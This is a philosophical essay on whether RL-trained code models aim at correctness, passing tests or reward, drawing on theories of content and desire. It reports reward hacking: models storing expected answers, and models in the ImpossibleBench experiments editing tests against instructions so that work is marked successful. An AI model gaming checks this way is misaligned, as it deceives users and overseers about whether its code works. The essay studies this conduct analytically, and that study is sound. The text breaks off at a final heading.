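Suppose a model has a state B, which occurs when a program has come out well, and a state D, which drives its work, and that together they cause it to submit the program. If D is the desire to submit a correct program, submitting fulfils D when the program is correct, so B is the belief that the program is correct. Conversely, if B is that belief, its truth guarantees that the model submits a correct program, so D is the desire to submit one. But the two inferences work equally well if we replace being correct with passing these tests throughout. They determine which belief goes with which desire, but not which pair the model has.

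Chandler adds that true beliefs often guarantee far more than the agent cares about. If the tests are sound and the program is correct, submitting it also guarantees that the tests pass. The rule for desires would then make passing part of the aim, even for a model that cared only about correctness.

### Whyte's rule for basic desires

Whyte's way out of the circle is to start from some basic desires whose content does not depend on any belief. In Chandler's formal version, G is what satisfies a desire D if and only if:

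1. D causes some action A, A causes G, and G causes D to end; and
2. D's ending makes it more likely that D will cause A in future.

If I want chocolate, go to the fridge and eat some, the chocolate ends my desire and makes me more likely to go to the fridge next time. Bertrand Russell's earlier theory used only the first effect, the ending of the desire. But a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. Whyte's second clause excludes both, because neither makes anyone more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it.

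In a code model, one event ends the desire D and another reinforces the behaviour. If the model stops editing when it reads "4 passed", that line of text ends D. The reinforcement comes later, when the learning algorithm changes the weights. The reward register is set too late to end D, so Whyte's rule excludes "reward register set" as D's content. A program that passes the visible tests meets both clauses of the rule, because it produces the line that ends D and the verdict that leads to the reward.

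With hidden tests, D ends when the model judges that the program is finished. To meet both clauses, G must then be a feature of the program that affects both the model's judgement and the grading. That feature could be correctness, but it could also be correctness on the usual inputs only.

### Imitation cherries

Whyte saw that the rule gives the wrong answer when people are fooled. Suppose a woman wants genuine cherries but can't tell them from good imitations. Eating imitation cherries ends her desire and makes her more likely to go back to the same seller. The rule therefore implies that imitation cherries were part of what she wanted.

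A false pass, in which an incorrect program passes the tests, is the counterpart of an imitation cherry. Training reinforced median-finding programs that gave wrong answers for even-length lists as strongly as it reinforced correct ones. If whatever reinforces a state satisfies it, a false pass satisfies the model's aim.

The rule can also fail when a desire is fulfilled without any behaviour being reinforced. If someone slips cherries into the woman's handbag without her noticing, her desire to have cherries is fulfilled, but nothing she did is reinforced. A correct program can likewise go unreinforced if a faulty test rejects it or if every other program in its group also passes.

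The analogy is weaker than it looks, though. We know imitation cherries cheat the woman because we know she wants real ones, but the theory still has to establish whether a false pass cheats the model.

### The idealised checker

Whyte repairs the account by saying that a basic desire is for whatever would satisfy it under normal conditions. To be what the agent desires, G must go on ending the desire and reinforcing the behaviour however much the agent's perception improves. With a keen enough palate, the woman would notice the imitations and stop buying them. "Normal" can't mean typical, because people may be wrong most of the time. Defining normal conditions as those under which people are reinforced only by what they want would assume the answer.

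An animal's own perception helps determine what reinforces its behaviour. In training, the checker determines what gets reinforced, and a more perceptive model might only become better at fooling it. On the closest translation of Whyte's condition, content is therefore whatever would still earn a reward however good the checker became.

Suppose we hide the tests and add one even-length list to the four odd-length ones. Of the eight median programs, only the two correct ones now pass, and their advantage rises to +1.73. The advantage of the other four that used to pass, the program with stored answers and the three that mishandle even-length lists, falls from +0.58 to −0.58. If we keep adding tests, or demand a proof, only correct programs will go on earning rewards. Passing the original four tests will not be enough, so this version of Whyte's rule favours "program is correct" over "these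 tests pass".

But "checker returns success" remains a candidate however much the checker improves, because the training software rewards a verdict of success from any checker. Similarly, "whatever tastes like a cherry to her" would go on reinforcing the woman's behaviour however keen her palate became. Whyte's repair removes candidates tied to one particular set of tests, but not those that change along with the checker.

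Anandi Hattiangadi objects that the repair is circular, because we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what they want. A defender could define improvement neutrally, as the ability to tell more things apart. This avoids the circularity but counts far too many changes as improvements. If the woman could distinguish cherries molecule by molecule, her reactions to them would tell us little about what she wants now. The new ability might even change her desire, so that she wanted only cherries of one exact acidity.

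A checker can also become more discriminating in several directions:

- It could demand a proof that the function meets the specification, which would favour "program is correct".
- It could run the function on the user's own temperature readings and ask whether the user is happy with the result, which would favour "user's intent met".
- It could time functions to the microsecond and reward only the fastest. The buggy function might then win, because it never has to average two middle values.

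All three distinguish between programs that scored the same on the original tests. Calling the proof an improvement and the stopwatch a distraction already assumes that correctness is the aim. The developers want correctness, but Whyte's rule was supposed to derive the aim from what reinforces the model.

Defining a model's aim as what an idealised checker would reward also leaves out differences between models. Suppose two models come out of the same training, and one always looks for a file of stored answers while the other never does. Under this definition, both have the same aim. If we instead imagine retraining them with an idealised checker, we may be describing different models with different aims.

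### Desires for one's own sensations

Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, argues that Whyte chose the wrong desires as basic. A fake with the right taste, smell and crunch will satisfy a desire for chocolate, so the rule can't give that desire its ordinary content. But some desires are only for a chocolate-like taste, which the fake does provide. Shojaeenejad therefore restricts the rule to immediate desires, which are for the agent's own sensory states. These include the urges that go with itching, hunger and thirst.

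The restriction avoids the circle because a taste can reinforce eating whether or not the eater has any beliefs about it. An infant, for example, can like a taste without thinking about it. These inclinations then fix the content of the simplest beliefs, which fix the content of further desires, and so on. To want genuine cherries rather than imitations, a person must first be able to think about what causes her experiences.

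In training, the counterpart of the taste would be an event that reinforces behaviour whenever it occurs, whatever its cause. "Reward register set" fits this description almost perfectly, since even a 1 stored by mistake reinforces the run, while a verdict of success reinforces nothing if the software fails to record it. The best answer to the circularity charge therefore makes the most proximal candidate, the setting of the reward register, the foundation of everything else.

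A register in the training software is probably not an inner state of the model. If we count the model and the software as one agent, its most basic desire is for the register to be set. If we count only the model, it may lack what the theory requires, an inner state that reinforces behaviour simply by occurring.

Proximal basic desires need not rule out distal aims. People who start with desires for tastes and comfort end up caring about their distant descendants. But Chandler argues that Whyte's method for explaining other desires in terms of basic ones can't work. To find a belief's truth condition, we need the fulfilment conditions of *every* desire with which it combines, including the non-basic ones that the method has yet to explain. For example, state B may lead a model to submit a function, to build on it and to tell the user that it works. From a basic desire for reward, we might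 work out what has to be true for submitting to succeed, but not what has to be true for the other two actions to succeed.

### Desire as what drives learning

Other philosophers kept the link to reinforcement but dropped the idea that desires end when satisfied. Dretske held that desires determine which outcomes drive learning. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory, in which an organism desires P if it uses representations of P to drive reward-based learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) quotes a later version by Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, in which to desire P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward". A reward here is anything that triggers this kind of learning, pleasant or not.

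One attraction of the theory is its verdict on Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has a disposition to turn on radios without seeming to want to. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, because on their theory a disposition to act is not enough for desire. A code model that always edits until the tests pass could likewise have the disposition without desiring that the tests pass.

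Their own example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who takes a step backwards and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile, but plausibly only as a sign of her approval. The smile is a sign of approval much as passing the tests is a sign of correctness. What Juan desires depends on how his brain connects the two. In training, engineers can read the software and see that a stored verdict triggers the learning. The desire is for "checker returns success" if the verdict represents the success of the checker's run, and for "program is correct" if it represents the quality of the program. Schroeder's theory doesn't settle which it represents, because it takes the content of representations for granted, so the disjunction problem arises again for the verdict.

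The theory also has the odd consequence that a released model would have no desires, even if it worked on a bug for a day. Schroeder compares a lasting desire to a light bulb connected to a switch. The desire exists even when nothing is triggering it, as long as the right representation would produce a learning signal. Freezing a model's weights removes that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the opposite oddity, that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires if it could represent and learn.

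Pober's revision of Arpaly and Schroeder's theory could move the desire into the model. An animal's reward system learns from the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expected, much as GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the way the system treats rewards on receipt, whereas Pober identifies them with what it *expects* to be rewarding. In one of Pober's examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have desired the taste before she tried it, because her brain was already set up to treat it as a reward.

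A code model never receives the reward register's value as it works, but it might predict how its program will score. If so, what it expects to be rewarded could differ from what training rewards. Pober mentions that addicts' reward systems over-predict how much reward a drug will bring. A model could similarly over-predict the reward for tidy code, and on the revised theory it would then desire tidy code. The revised theory at least makes the aim depend on something inside the model that researchers can look for.

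Papineau identifies the content of a desire with the effect for which selection favoured it. For animals, this can conflict with the reward theories. An artificial sweetener reinforces eating, although the taste for sweet things evolved because sugar is nourishing. This conflict does not arise for code models, because the event that reinforces a run is also the event through which training selects it. Papineau's approach has an advantage over theories based on dispositions. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player whose belief that a certain serve will cause a double fault makes him nervous enough to serve that way. The belief disposes him to double-fault, but causing double faults is not its function. Likewise, if mentioning a shortcut makes a model more likely to take it, the shortcut is part of the model's aim only if training favoured that tendency for its results.

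### Butlin on goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, considers the whole system rather than any state within it. According to Dretske, an agent must have learned to produce some output in response to an inner state, partly because that state correlates with something in the environment. Butlin points out that AlexNet, an image classifier, meets this condition because it learned to answer "panda" in response to inner patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

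AlexNet was trained with the right label for each picture, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and training reinforces early outputs that make later rewards possible. Butlin argues that this kind of learning gives a system goals.

A code model trained over multiple turns qualifies as an agent on Butlin's account. Running the tests early earns no reward in itself, but the results help the model find a bug, and GRPO then reinforces the whole run. Single-turn training is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as an output. Each token affects the input for the next, but if the whole program is one output, there is no later input for it to affect. The model then resembles a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and Butlin does not generally count such systems as agents.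 On Butlin's account, unlike the reward theories, a model can keep its goals when its weights are frozen, because its outputs still result from the same learning.

Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater cumulative reward over an episode. Taken literally, this favours "reward register set" as the code model's goal. But Butlin says the account is not meant to describe what it is to have a goal in mind. It provides a standard for judging what the system does, and a standard can apply to a system even if none of the system's states represents it. The argument therefore supports attributing a goal to a code model, but not attributing content to any directive state inside it.

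Butlin also holds that a system trained by supervised learning to mimic an agent would have no goals, even if it behaved exactly like the agent. If the agent looked for stored answers, so would the mimic. Knowing that only the agent has a goal would not help a developer predict what either will do.

### Do models seek reward?

AI safety researchers also disagree about what reinforcement makes a model want. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained agents probably won't care mainly about reward. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which were about rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to want to press it.

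Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates the argument by comparing training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. The descendants will sit on command, although no dog was ever given a treat. Ringer is objecting to the way people often reason that a model will deceive its reviewers to get more reward, which treats reward as something the model receives.

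Ringer's comparison, if right, counts against applying Whyte's rule to code models at all, because Whyte's agents are present when the outcome occurs and the outcome ends their desire. Papineau's theory would fit better, since it needs only a history of selection. But training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, which is closer to how a single dog learns than to breeding.

Turner also answers the objection that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for reward. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. This is Fodor's problem again. Sober would reply that there was selection *of* reaching red objects but not *for* it. Turner's point still holds, because an agent that wanted red objects would have earned just as much reward.

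The argument works equally well against anyone who thinks that training must produce a desire for correctness. It also depends on the candidates always occurring together, and false passes are exceptions. Whenever a model can earn a reward by storing the answers, an aim of passing does better than an aim of correctness. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an aim of correctness may still survive, because a model that never tries a particular hack never gets rewarded for it.

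Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Many models have stored expected answers instead of solving the problem. Turner has since replied that this is a different behaviour, though it may look like the same preference. Storing the answers is evidence that a model aims at "these tests pass" rather than "program is correct", but the model is still producing a program that passes. To show that it aims at "reward register set", we would need to see it choose setting the register over passing the tests, for instance by overwriting the number in the register after its program had failed.

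Ringer discusses a case in which the two descriptions are even harder to separate. The reward is the number of times the letter "e" appears in the output, and the model tries to write as many as it can. Ringer calls this model a letter-"e" maximiser, not a reward maximiser, because it isn't trying to make the reward code return a high number. A critic replied that the distinction makes no difference, which is true of the model's behaviour while the code works. But if a bug made the code count the letter "a" instead, and the model knew about it, a reward maximiser would switch to writing "a", while a letter-"e" maximiser would keep writing "e".

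The learning algorithm matters too. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, which include GRPO. Butlin describes a different kind of algorithm, R-Max, which keeps a table of the expected reward in each situation and looks several steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. R-Max therefore has a state that represents reward and guides its choices, but nothing in GRPO requires a code model to have one.

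Turner originally expected agents to develop values other than reward before they knew anything about reward. But a language model has been trained on text about rewards, test suites and reward hacking before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that such a model could already be thinking about reward in some way, and that training could strengthen those thoughts. Turner still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a reward optimiser.

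*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why a difference between two models can matter even if it never shows up in training. One model might seek reward, while another has a patchwork of habits, such as storing answers when it can see the tests. Both could earn the highest possible reward. After release, the reward-seeker might invent new ways of getting reward in situations not covered by training, while the model with the patchwork of habits probably would not. Any theory that infers a model's aim from what reinforced its behaviour will struggle to tell these models apart, since the same outcomes reinforced both.

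Even "reward register set" is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that wants a high total reward for the whole episode from one that wants a high return on its current action. The return is

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.5 and the model can have either 0.6 now or 1 at the next step, taking 0.6 gives the higher return on the current action, but waiting gives the higher total. When training gives a single reward at the end of the run and does not discount it, as is common for language models, the two quantities are equal at every step, and reinforcement can't favour either aim over the other.

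## Content taken from designers, test writers and human language

If several aims would have earned a model the same rewards, the rewards can't determine which aim it has. But either of two other influences in a code model's history might give its states distal content. People wrote the tests because they wanted programs that work, and would have written different ones if they had wanted something else. The model also learned, before it ran any tests, from human text in which people distinguish passing the tests from being correct.

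### Functions that come from a maker

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes roughly two ways for a thing to get a function. It can, like a heart, be a copy of earlier things and exist because of what they did. Or a device can produce it as a means of performing the device's own function, which gives it a derived function even if nothing quite like it existed before.

Millikan's standard example is the honeybee's waggle dance, which directs other bees to nectar. Suppose a bee dances for a spot in the southeast that no bee has danced for before. Selection can't have favoured this dance, but it did favour the mechanism that produces dances, which has the function of sending bees to wherever the nectar is. The new dance therefore has the derived function of sending bees southeast. Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*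 that a product inherits only the functions its producer performs by first making the product, but not the function of making it.

The definition also covers artefacts. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that someone uses to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood. The screwdriver inherits the function of driving that screw from the user's intention. Intentions can pass on functions because, for Millikan, they have functions of their own, which match their contents. Artefacts can also fail to perform their functions, as when a can opener won't open any can but is still a can opener.

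Philosophers disagree about how much the maker's intention matters to an artifact's function. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the usual appeal to intention fatally flawed and prefers a historical account like Millikan's. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, combines the two approaches. In a paradigm case of an artifact with function F, people have reproduced things of its type partly because they did F, and someone designs, makes or means to use this one for F. Test suites fit this account well. Programmers keep writing them because they catch bugs, and whoever wrote the four median tests meant them to catch wrong medians. Catching wrong medians is therefore the tests' function, although they miss every program that goes wrong only on even-length lists.

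### From the test writer's purpose to the model's states

A training procedure is an artefact too. Applied to code models, Millikan's definition supports this argument:

1. Developers build and keep training procedures in order to get models that write the programs users want.
2. So a training procedure has the function of meeting users' intent by producing such models.
3. It produces them by shaping internal states that guide their writing.
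4. A product inherits those functions of its producer that lie beyond making it.
5. So these states have the derived function of helping to meet users' intent.
6. The content of a directive state is what it has the function of bringing about.
7. So the content of these states is "user's intent met".

Selection now acts at two levels, since rewards select the model's states and people select the tests and procedures that give the rewards. Roloff's restriction here excludes "reward register set", which looked like a strong candidate at the level of rewards. The training software sets the register while producing the model, so setting it does not lie beyond the model's production. The restriction also excludes passing the training tests and getting a verdict of success from the checker, because these too are steps in making the model.

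The series continues past the user. Users who get what they want keep paying, so "the developer earns money" comes after "user's intent met" and is also a derived function. One could answer that revenue is a constant purpose behind every program, as nectar is behind every bee dance, while a state's content depends on what varies. This answer works for directive states that differ from one request to the next. It works less well for an indicative state that separates good programs from bad ones, because bad programs lose customers and so revenue varies too.

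A derived function is also not enough to give a state content, because the state must also play the right part in a system that uses it. People make the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, to protect its owner from the evil eye. Artiga counts this as its function although no nazar has ever performed it, but nothing in the amulet represents the evil eye.

### Hijacked training

A state can get one function from the rewards and a different one from the developers' purposes. Philosophers have argued about a similar conflict in drug addiction. Normally, a rewarding experience makes the brain release dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind whatever the animal just did. Drugs such as nicotine cause the release directly. According to Roloff, Garson and Papineau argue that the strengthened connections have the function of getting the drug, and that this function does not come from the normal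 operation of the conditioning system.

Roloff replies that the connections still have derived functions. Millikan requires only that the producer made them in *approximately* the normal way. Here dopamine strengthened connections as it always does, and only the cause of its release was unusual.

A program that stores the expected answers resembles the drug. GRPO makes it more likely, as it does any rewarded program, but the reward did not come from solving the task. On Roloff's view, the states behind such a program still have the function of helping users and fail to perform it. On Garson and Papineau's view, their function is to pass the tests. Roloff accepts that a state could have both functions, but then we need a reason to take its content from one rather than the other, so the disjunction problem returns. The derived function of helping users explains why the developers have grounds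 for complaint, while the function that comes from the rewards is a better guide to what the model will do when it next finds a file of answers.

Millikan also does not specify how close the approximation must be, so it is unclear how many false passes a training run could reward before its products lost their derived function.

### Three developers

The two-level argument is more convincing when what people want has affected the model. This can happen in different ways, or not at all.

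**The developer repairs the tests and retrains.** Users complain that a model's median function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 10]. The developer adds a test that expects 2.5 and retrains the model. Programs that mishandle even-length lists now fail the tests, and training changes the states that led to them. If the users had wanted the lower of the two middle values, the developer would have added a test that expected 2, and training would have favoured different programs. So the users' intent made a causal difference to the new states, as Sober's test for "selection for" requires, but not to the old model's states, which were in place before anyone complained.

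**The developer withholds the finished model.** Suppose the developer finds after training that a model writes too many incorrect programs, and decides not to release it. This decision doesn't change the model's weights. The developer's intent explains why nobody is using the model, but not why it has the states it has, just as a publisher's rejection doesn't explain a novel's plot.

Withholding a model can still affect later ones. If a developer trains several models, keeps one and starts the next round of training from its weights, the next model inherits the kept model's states. The developer's choice then helps explain why those states exist. If rejecting a model only leads the developer to improve the tests, this is a case of repair and retraining.

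**The developer never notices the fault.** The tests, rewards and weights would have been the same whatever the users wanted for even-length lists, so their wishes about those lists had no effect on the states. Their intent did affect the tests in another way, because the author wrote tests that reject the mean in order to give them a median. The derived function is still the same as in the case of repair, because the developer built the training procedure for the same purpose. Derived functions can therefore include wishes that never influenced the model.

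### Whose content is it?

Two laboratories could run exactly the same training, down to the faulty tests and the random choices, for different purposes. One might want a useful coding assistant, and the other a model that writes false passes, in order to study them. Both runs would give every program the same reward and produce identical weights. If the makers' purposes determined content, the first model's states would be about what users want, and the second's would be about passing without being correct. But the two models would write the same programs in the same circumstances, so this difference in content would explain nothing about what either does.

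A teleosemanticist can't reject this result just because the models are identical. Millikan accepts that if a molecule-for-molecule double of a person came together by accident, its heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because it would have no history of selection. The two models, however, have the same history of selection by reward and differ only in what their makers hoped for, so the supposed content seems to belong to the makers.

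Millikan could reply that derived content can still belong to the thing that has it. On Millikan's account, human beliefs are also products of mechanisms with functions, and nobody thinks their contents belong to evolution rather than to us. Millikan even holds that no interesting theoretical line separates biological purposes from intentional ones, but *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) disputes this.

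The reply shows that deriving from something else doesn't disqualify content, but the bee and the model still differ. The bee's dance-producing mechanism responds to where the nectar is, so a different location leads to a different dance. A training procedure responds to users' wishes only when someone turns them into requests, tests or ratings. Where that has happened, as with repair, "user's intent met" can reasonably be considered part of the model's own content. With the unnoticed fault, that content belongs to the model no more than protection from the evil eye belongs to the nazar.

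### How text can connect a model to the world

Most of what people want from programs reaches a model through language. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model trained on text can have states that refer to anything beyond text. For a state to refer to something, they argue, it must carry information about that thing, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

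The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have spoken and written about it. A model that learns from human writing extends this chain of communication by one step.

The selection condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two ways a state could acquire a further function that involves the world. One is preference tuning, which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. In their simplified example, the judges consider only factual accuracy, so training keeps states because they help the model give accurate answers, and the accuracy of an answer depends on the world.

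The other way is pretraining alone. Sometimes the most effective way to predict a text is to keep track of what it describes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that the training of language models meets teleosemantics' demand for a selective process. It discusses a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes could decode from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A powerful enough probe might compute this from a mere record of the moves, so researchers also alter such states to check that the model uses them. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the argument from pretraining the more tentative of the two, and find it most plausible in formally constrained domains like this one.

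Neither argument was designed to solve the disjunction problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the traditional worries about the determinacy of content are misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. Their arguments help to show that a state can be about more than patterns in text. But whether a program passes its tests and whether it is correct both go beyond patterns in text, so we need a further argument to decide which of the two a state is about.

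### Text that separates passing from correctness

Pretraining can provide part of that argument, because people write about programs that pass their tests but are incorrect. Suppose a bug report begins, "All four tests pass, but the median of [1, 2, 3, 10] comes out as 3." To predict the rest, a model has to treat the program as wrong even though it passed. A model with separate states for "these tests pass" and "program is correct" would predict such reports better than a model with one state for both, so pretraining could favour separate states. The frog had no comparable training. Text may even overrepresent incorrect programs that pass their tests, since people have little to write about when a program passes its tests and then works.

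Programs are also a formally constrained domain. The rules of a programming language determine what a program returns, much as the rules of Othello determine the board after each move. If a text contains a program followed by its output, a model can predict the output better by working out what the program does.

Pretraining rewards the likely continuation rather than the true one, as Williams emphasises. If everyone on a forum praises a program with a bug that nobody has noticed, a model is rewarded for predicting more praise. The model's state might then be about what programmers call correct rather than what is correct. Records of what programs returned help more than praise, because they show a program's behaviour whether or not anyone understood it.

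### What reward training does to earlier content

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is too marginal a part of training to determine whether a model's states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether those states have content is a separate question from how impressive the model is, so a small amount of tuning can introduce a new standard of success. If they are right, training on tests could also introduce a new standard, and a state that was about correctness after pretraining might stop being about it.

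Take three median programs that all pass the four odd-length tests. The first is correct, the second goes wrong on even-length lists, and the third stores the expected answers. Suppose that after pretraining a certain state occurs when the model reads the correct program, but not when it reads the other two. Training on tests could then have several effects:

- It could **keep** the content. The state still occurs only for the correct program, and the model has simply learned to submit when it occurs.
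- It could **narrow** the content. The state now occurs for the program with the even-length bug too, but not for the stored answers. Its content might have become "right on the inputs that test writers usually think of".
- It could **replace** the content. The state now occurs for all three programs, and its content has become "these tests pass".

The narrowed content fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model's contents may be partly alien, because training can favour tracking features that people have no concept for.

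If the state starts to occur under different conditions, its content may have changed, or it may still be about correctness and be wrong more often. On a selection theory, the answer depends on why the new pattern lasted. There is a case for new content if the pattern lasted because submitting the faulty program earned rewards, but if it was a side effect of some unrelated change, the content is the same and the state is in error. The answer also depends on whether the theory gives more weight to recent selection or to the much longer history of pretraining.

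Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiment implies that inspecting the finished weights could not settle whether a state is about correctness or about passing the tests. They imagine two models with identical weights. One reached them through pretraining and preference tuning, and the other reached them through pretraining alone, by extraordinary luck. The lucky model lacks whatever content the other got from tuning. If the second stage had been training on tests instead, both models would still be in the same state when reading the program with the even-length bug. That state could be a mistake about correctness in the lucky model and an accurate state about passing in the other.

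Some features of training favour keeping the old content. When every program in a group passes, GRPO does not change the weights. Training from human feedback is also designed to keep a model reasonably close to its original behaviour, and a similar constraint in training on tests would penalise changes that disrupt the state's older uses, such as predicting bug reports.

Training can also change a state's role without changing its content. Before training, a state about correctness might determine when the model submits its code. After training, a state about passing the tests might determine this instead, while the state about correctness could still occur, with the same content, whenever the model discusses bugs.

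### What the word "correct" means when a model writes it

Grindrod thinks we should use theories of *linguistic* meaning to work out what a model's words mean, rather than look for the meaning in its internal states, because those theories explain how words get their meaning from an existing language. Grindrod applies two of them, Gareth Evans's account of naming practices and Millikan's account of language, and concludes that the outputs of language models are meaningful even if the models lack the kind of content that minds have. On this view, when a model writes "this program is correct", the sentence means what it means in English. If the program fails on even-length lists, the sentence is false, even if the internal state that led the model to write it was accurate about the tests.

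*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* takes the opposite view, arguing that most expressions have several possible interpretations, that a speaker's intentions are needed to select one, and that language models lack such intentions. For example, some programmers call code "correct" only if it meets its specification, while others call it that when it has passed its tests. Sometimes the conversation makes clear which interpretation is meant. If a user asks whether the function works for every list of numbers and the model answers "yes", it is hard to interpret that answer as being only about four tests.

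Even if a model's words have their ordinary meanings, the state that drives its code may be about something else. A student can define a valid argument correctly and still mark as valid every argument whose conclusion they like. Likewise, a model might explain to a user why a median program fails on [1, 2, 3, 10], then submit that program as soon as the four tests pass. Pretraining shaped its use of the word "correct", while rewards shaped its decision to submit, so the same state may not be behind both.

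The gap may be smaller in models that reason in writing before they act. If a model writes "the tests may not cover even-length lists" and then repairs the function, the sentence seems to help guide its code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the base model, the temporary state of the whole system or a loop of tool use that extends over time. If the written reasoning is part of what has content, the public meaning of "correct" could help determine the model's aim. But a model can write the sentence about even-length lists and still submit the faulty function. The sentence bears on the aim only if the model would have written a different program without it.

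## What experiments on code models can tell apart

Researchers can test whether an instruction, a test suite or an internal state affects the program a model writes. But an experiment can distinguish two of the five candidates only in a case where one holds and the other does not. Ordinary coding tasks provide few such cases, so several groups have built them, mostly by making the tests conflict with the written request.

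### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in the benchmarks SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, the latter a collection of short algorithmic problems, so that no program could both meet the specification and pass. In the "one-off" version of a task, one test expects a wrong output. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different outputs for the same input. For a median function, a one-off suite might expect 3 for [1, 2, 3, 10] instead of 2.5, while a conflicting suite might expect both. The models had instructions not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification.

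GPT-5 was nevertheless marked successful on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Which contents these successes separate depends on how the model achieved them. If a program gives the wrong output that an altered test requires, "these tests pass" can be true while "program is correct" is false. If the model edits the tests, the checker returns success although the program still fails the original suite. The program may even be correct, because a model could disobey the user by repairing the mistaken test and still write a correct median function.

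On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got more than 79% of their successes by editing tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. The behaviour of two models with the same overall success rate can therefore fit different candidate contents.

These models' behaviour changed a great deal with the wording of the request. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest ones, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the specification "and pass all tests", which was impossible. If GPT-5 simply aimed at passing regardless of the specification, a sentence about what the user prefers should have made little difference.

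Letting the models hand the task to a human had a similar effect. It cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A model determined to pass would have no reason to hand over the task, since that means giving up the pass. In the main experiment, the software reported each failure and kept the models working for a fixed number of turns, so some may have found no other way to finish. But their instructions clearly prohibited what they did, so a misunderstanding about the user's wishes is unlikely to explain every case.

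### Following the tests as a guess about the user

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, built 67 conflicts, each between two versions of a small function that differ in one respect. They gave the model documentation for one version and three tests for the other, without saying which to follow. For a median function, the documentation might specify the mean of the two middle values while the tests require the lower one. The experimenters swapped both the versions' roles and the order of presentation, which gave four trials per conflict and 268 for each of the 12 models. Hidden tests then showed which version each program followed.

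Among the trials with a clear answer, Gemma-3-4B-IT followed the tests 16.5% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 17.4%. At the high end, Kimi-K3 followed them in 94.0% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 97.1%. The most capable models followed the tests in a large majority of these trials, although the rate did not rise steadily with capability.

The 97.1% figure can't be read as a rate of reward hacking, because a model may follow the tests in order to do what the user wants. Someone who writes a test expecting 2 for [1, 2, 3, 10] tells the model something about what they want, and more precisely than in most documentation. A model that aims to meet the user's intent will follow the tests if it believes they show that intent. A model that aims to make the tests pass will also follow them, even if it has no view about the user. As with Whyte's beliefs and desires, each aim fits the behaviour if we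 pair it with a suitable belief. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the result as a choice between two intended behaviours, neither of which is always right, since tests can be out of date or mistaken.

The results on the hidden tests give some reason to prefer the more charitable interpretation. There were only three visible tests, so a model could easily have written a program that was right only on those inputs. But depending on the model, only 1.1% to 6.0% of trials produced a program that passed the visible tests and fitted neither version on the hidden ones. In most trials, then, the models inferred a general rule from the tests and implemented it, as we would expect if they treated tests as evidence about the function they should write. This evidence is weakened by the fact that training with hidden tests also rewards a habit of writing general rules, whatever the model's aim.

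In a related experiment with mathematical functions, models had to apply one of two conflicting rules to a new input. Sometimes one rule was stated in plain language and the other was given as a list of examples. In those cases, GPT-5-nano followed the examples about half of the time, whereas in the programming experiment it followed the tests 85.7% of the time. Tests on code may influence the model more than other examples do because training rewarded passing them, or because programmers treat them as authoritative. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

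### Passing a second suite

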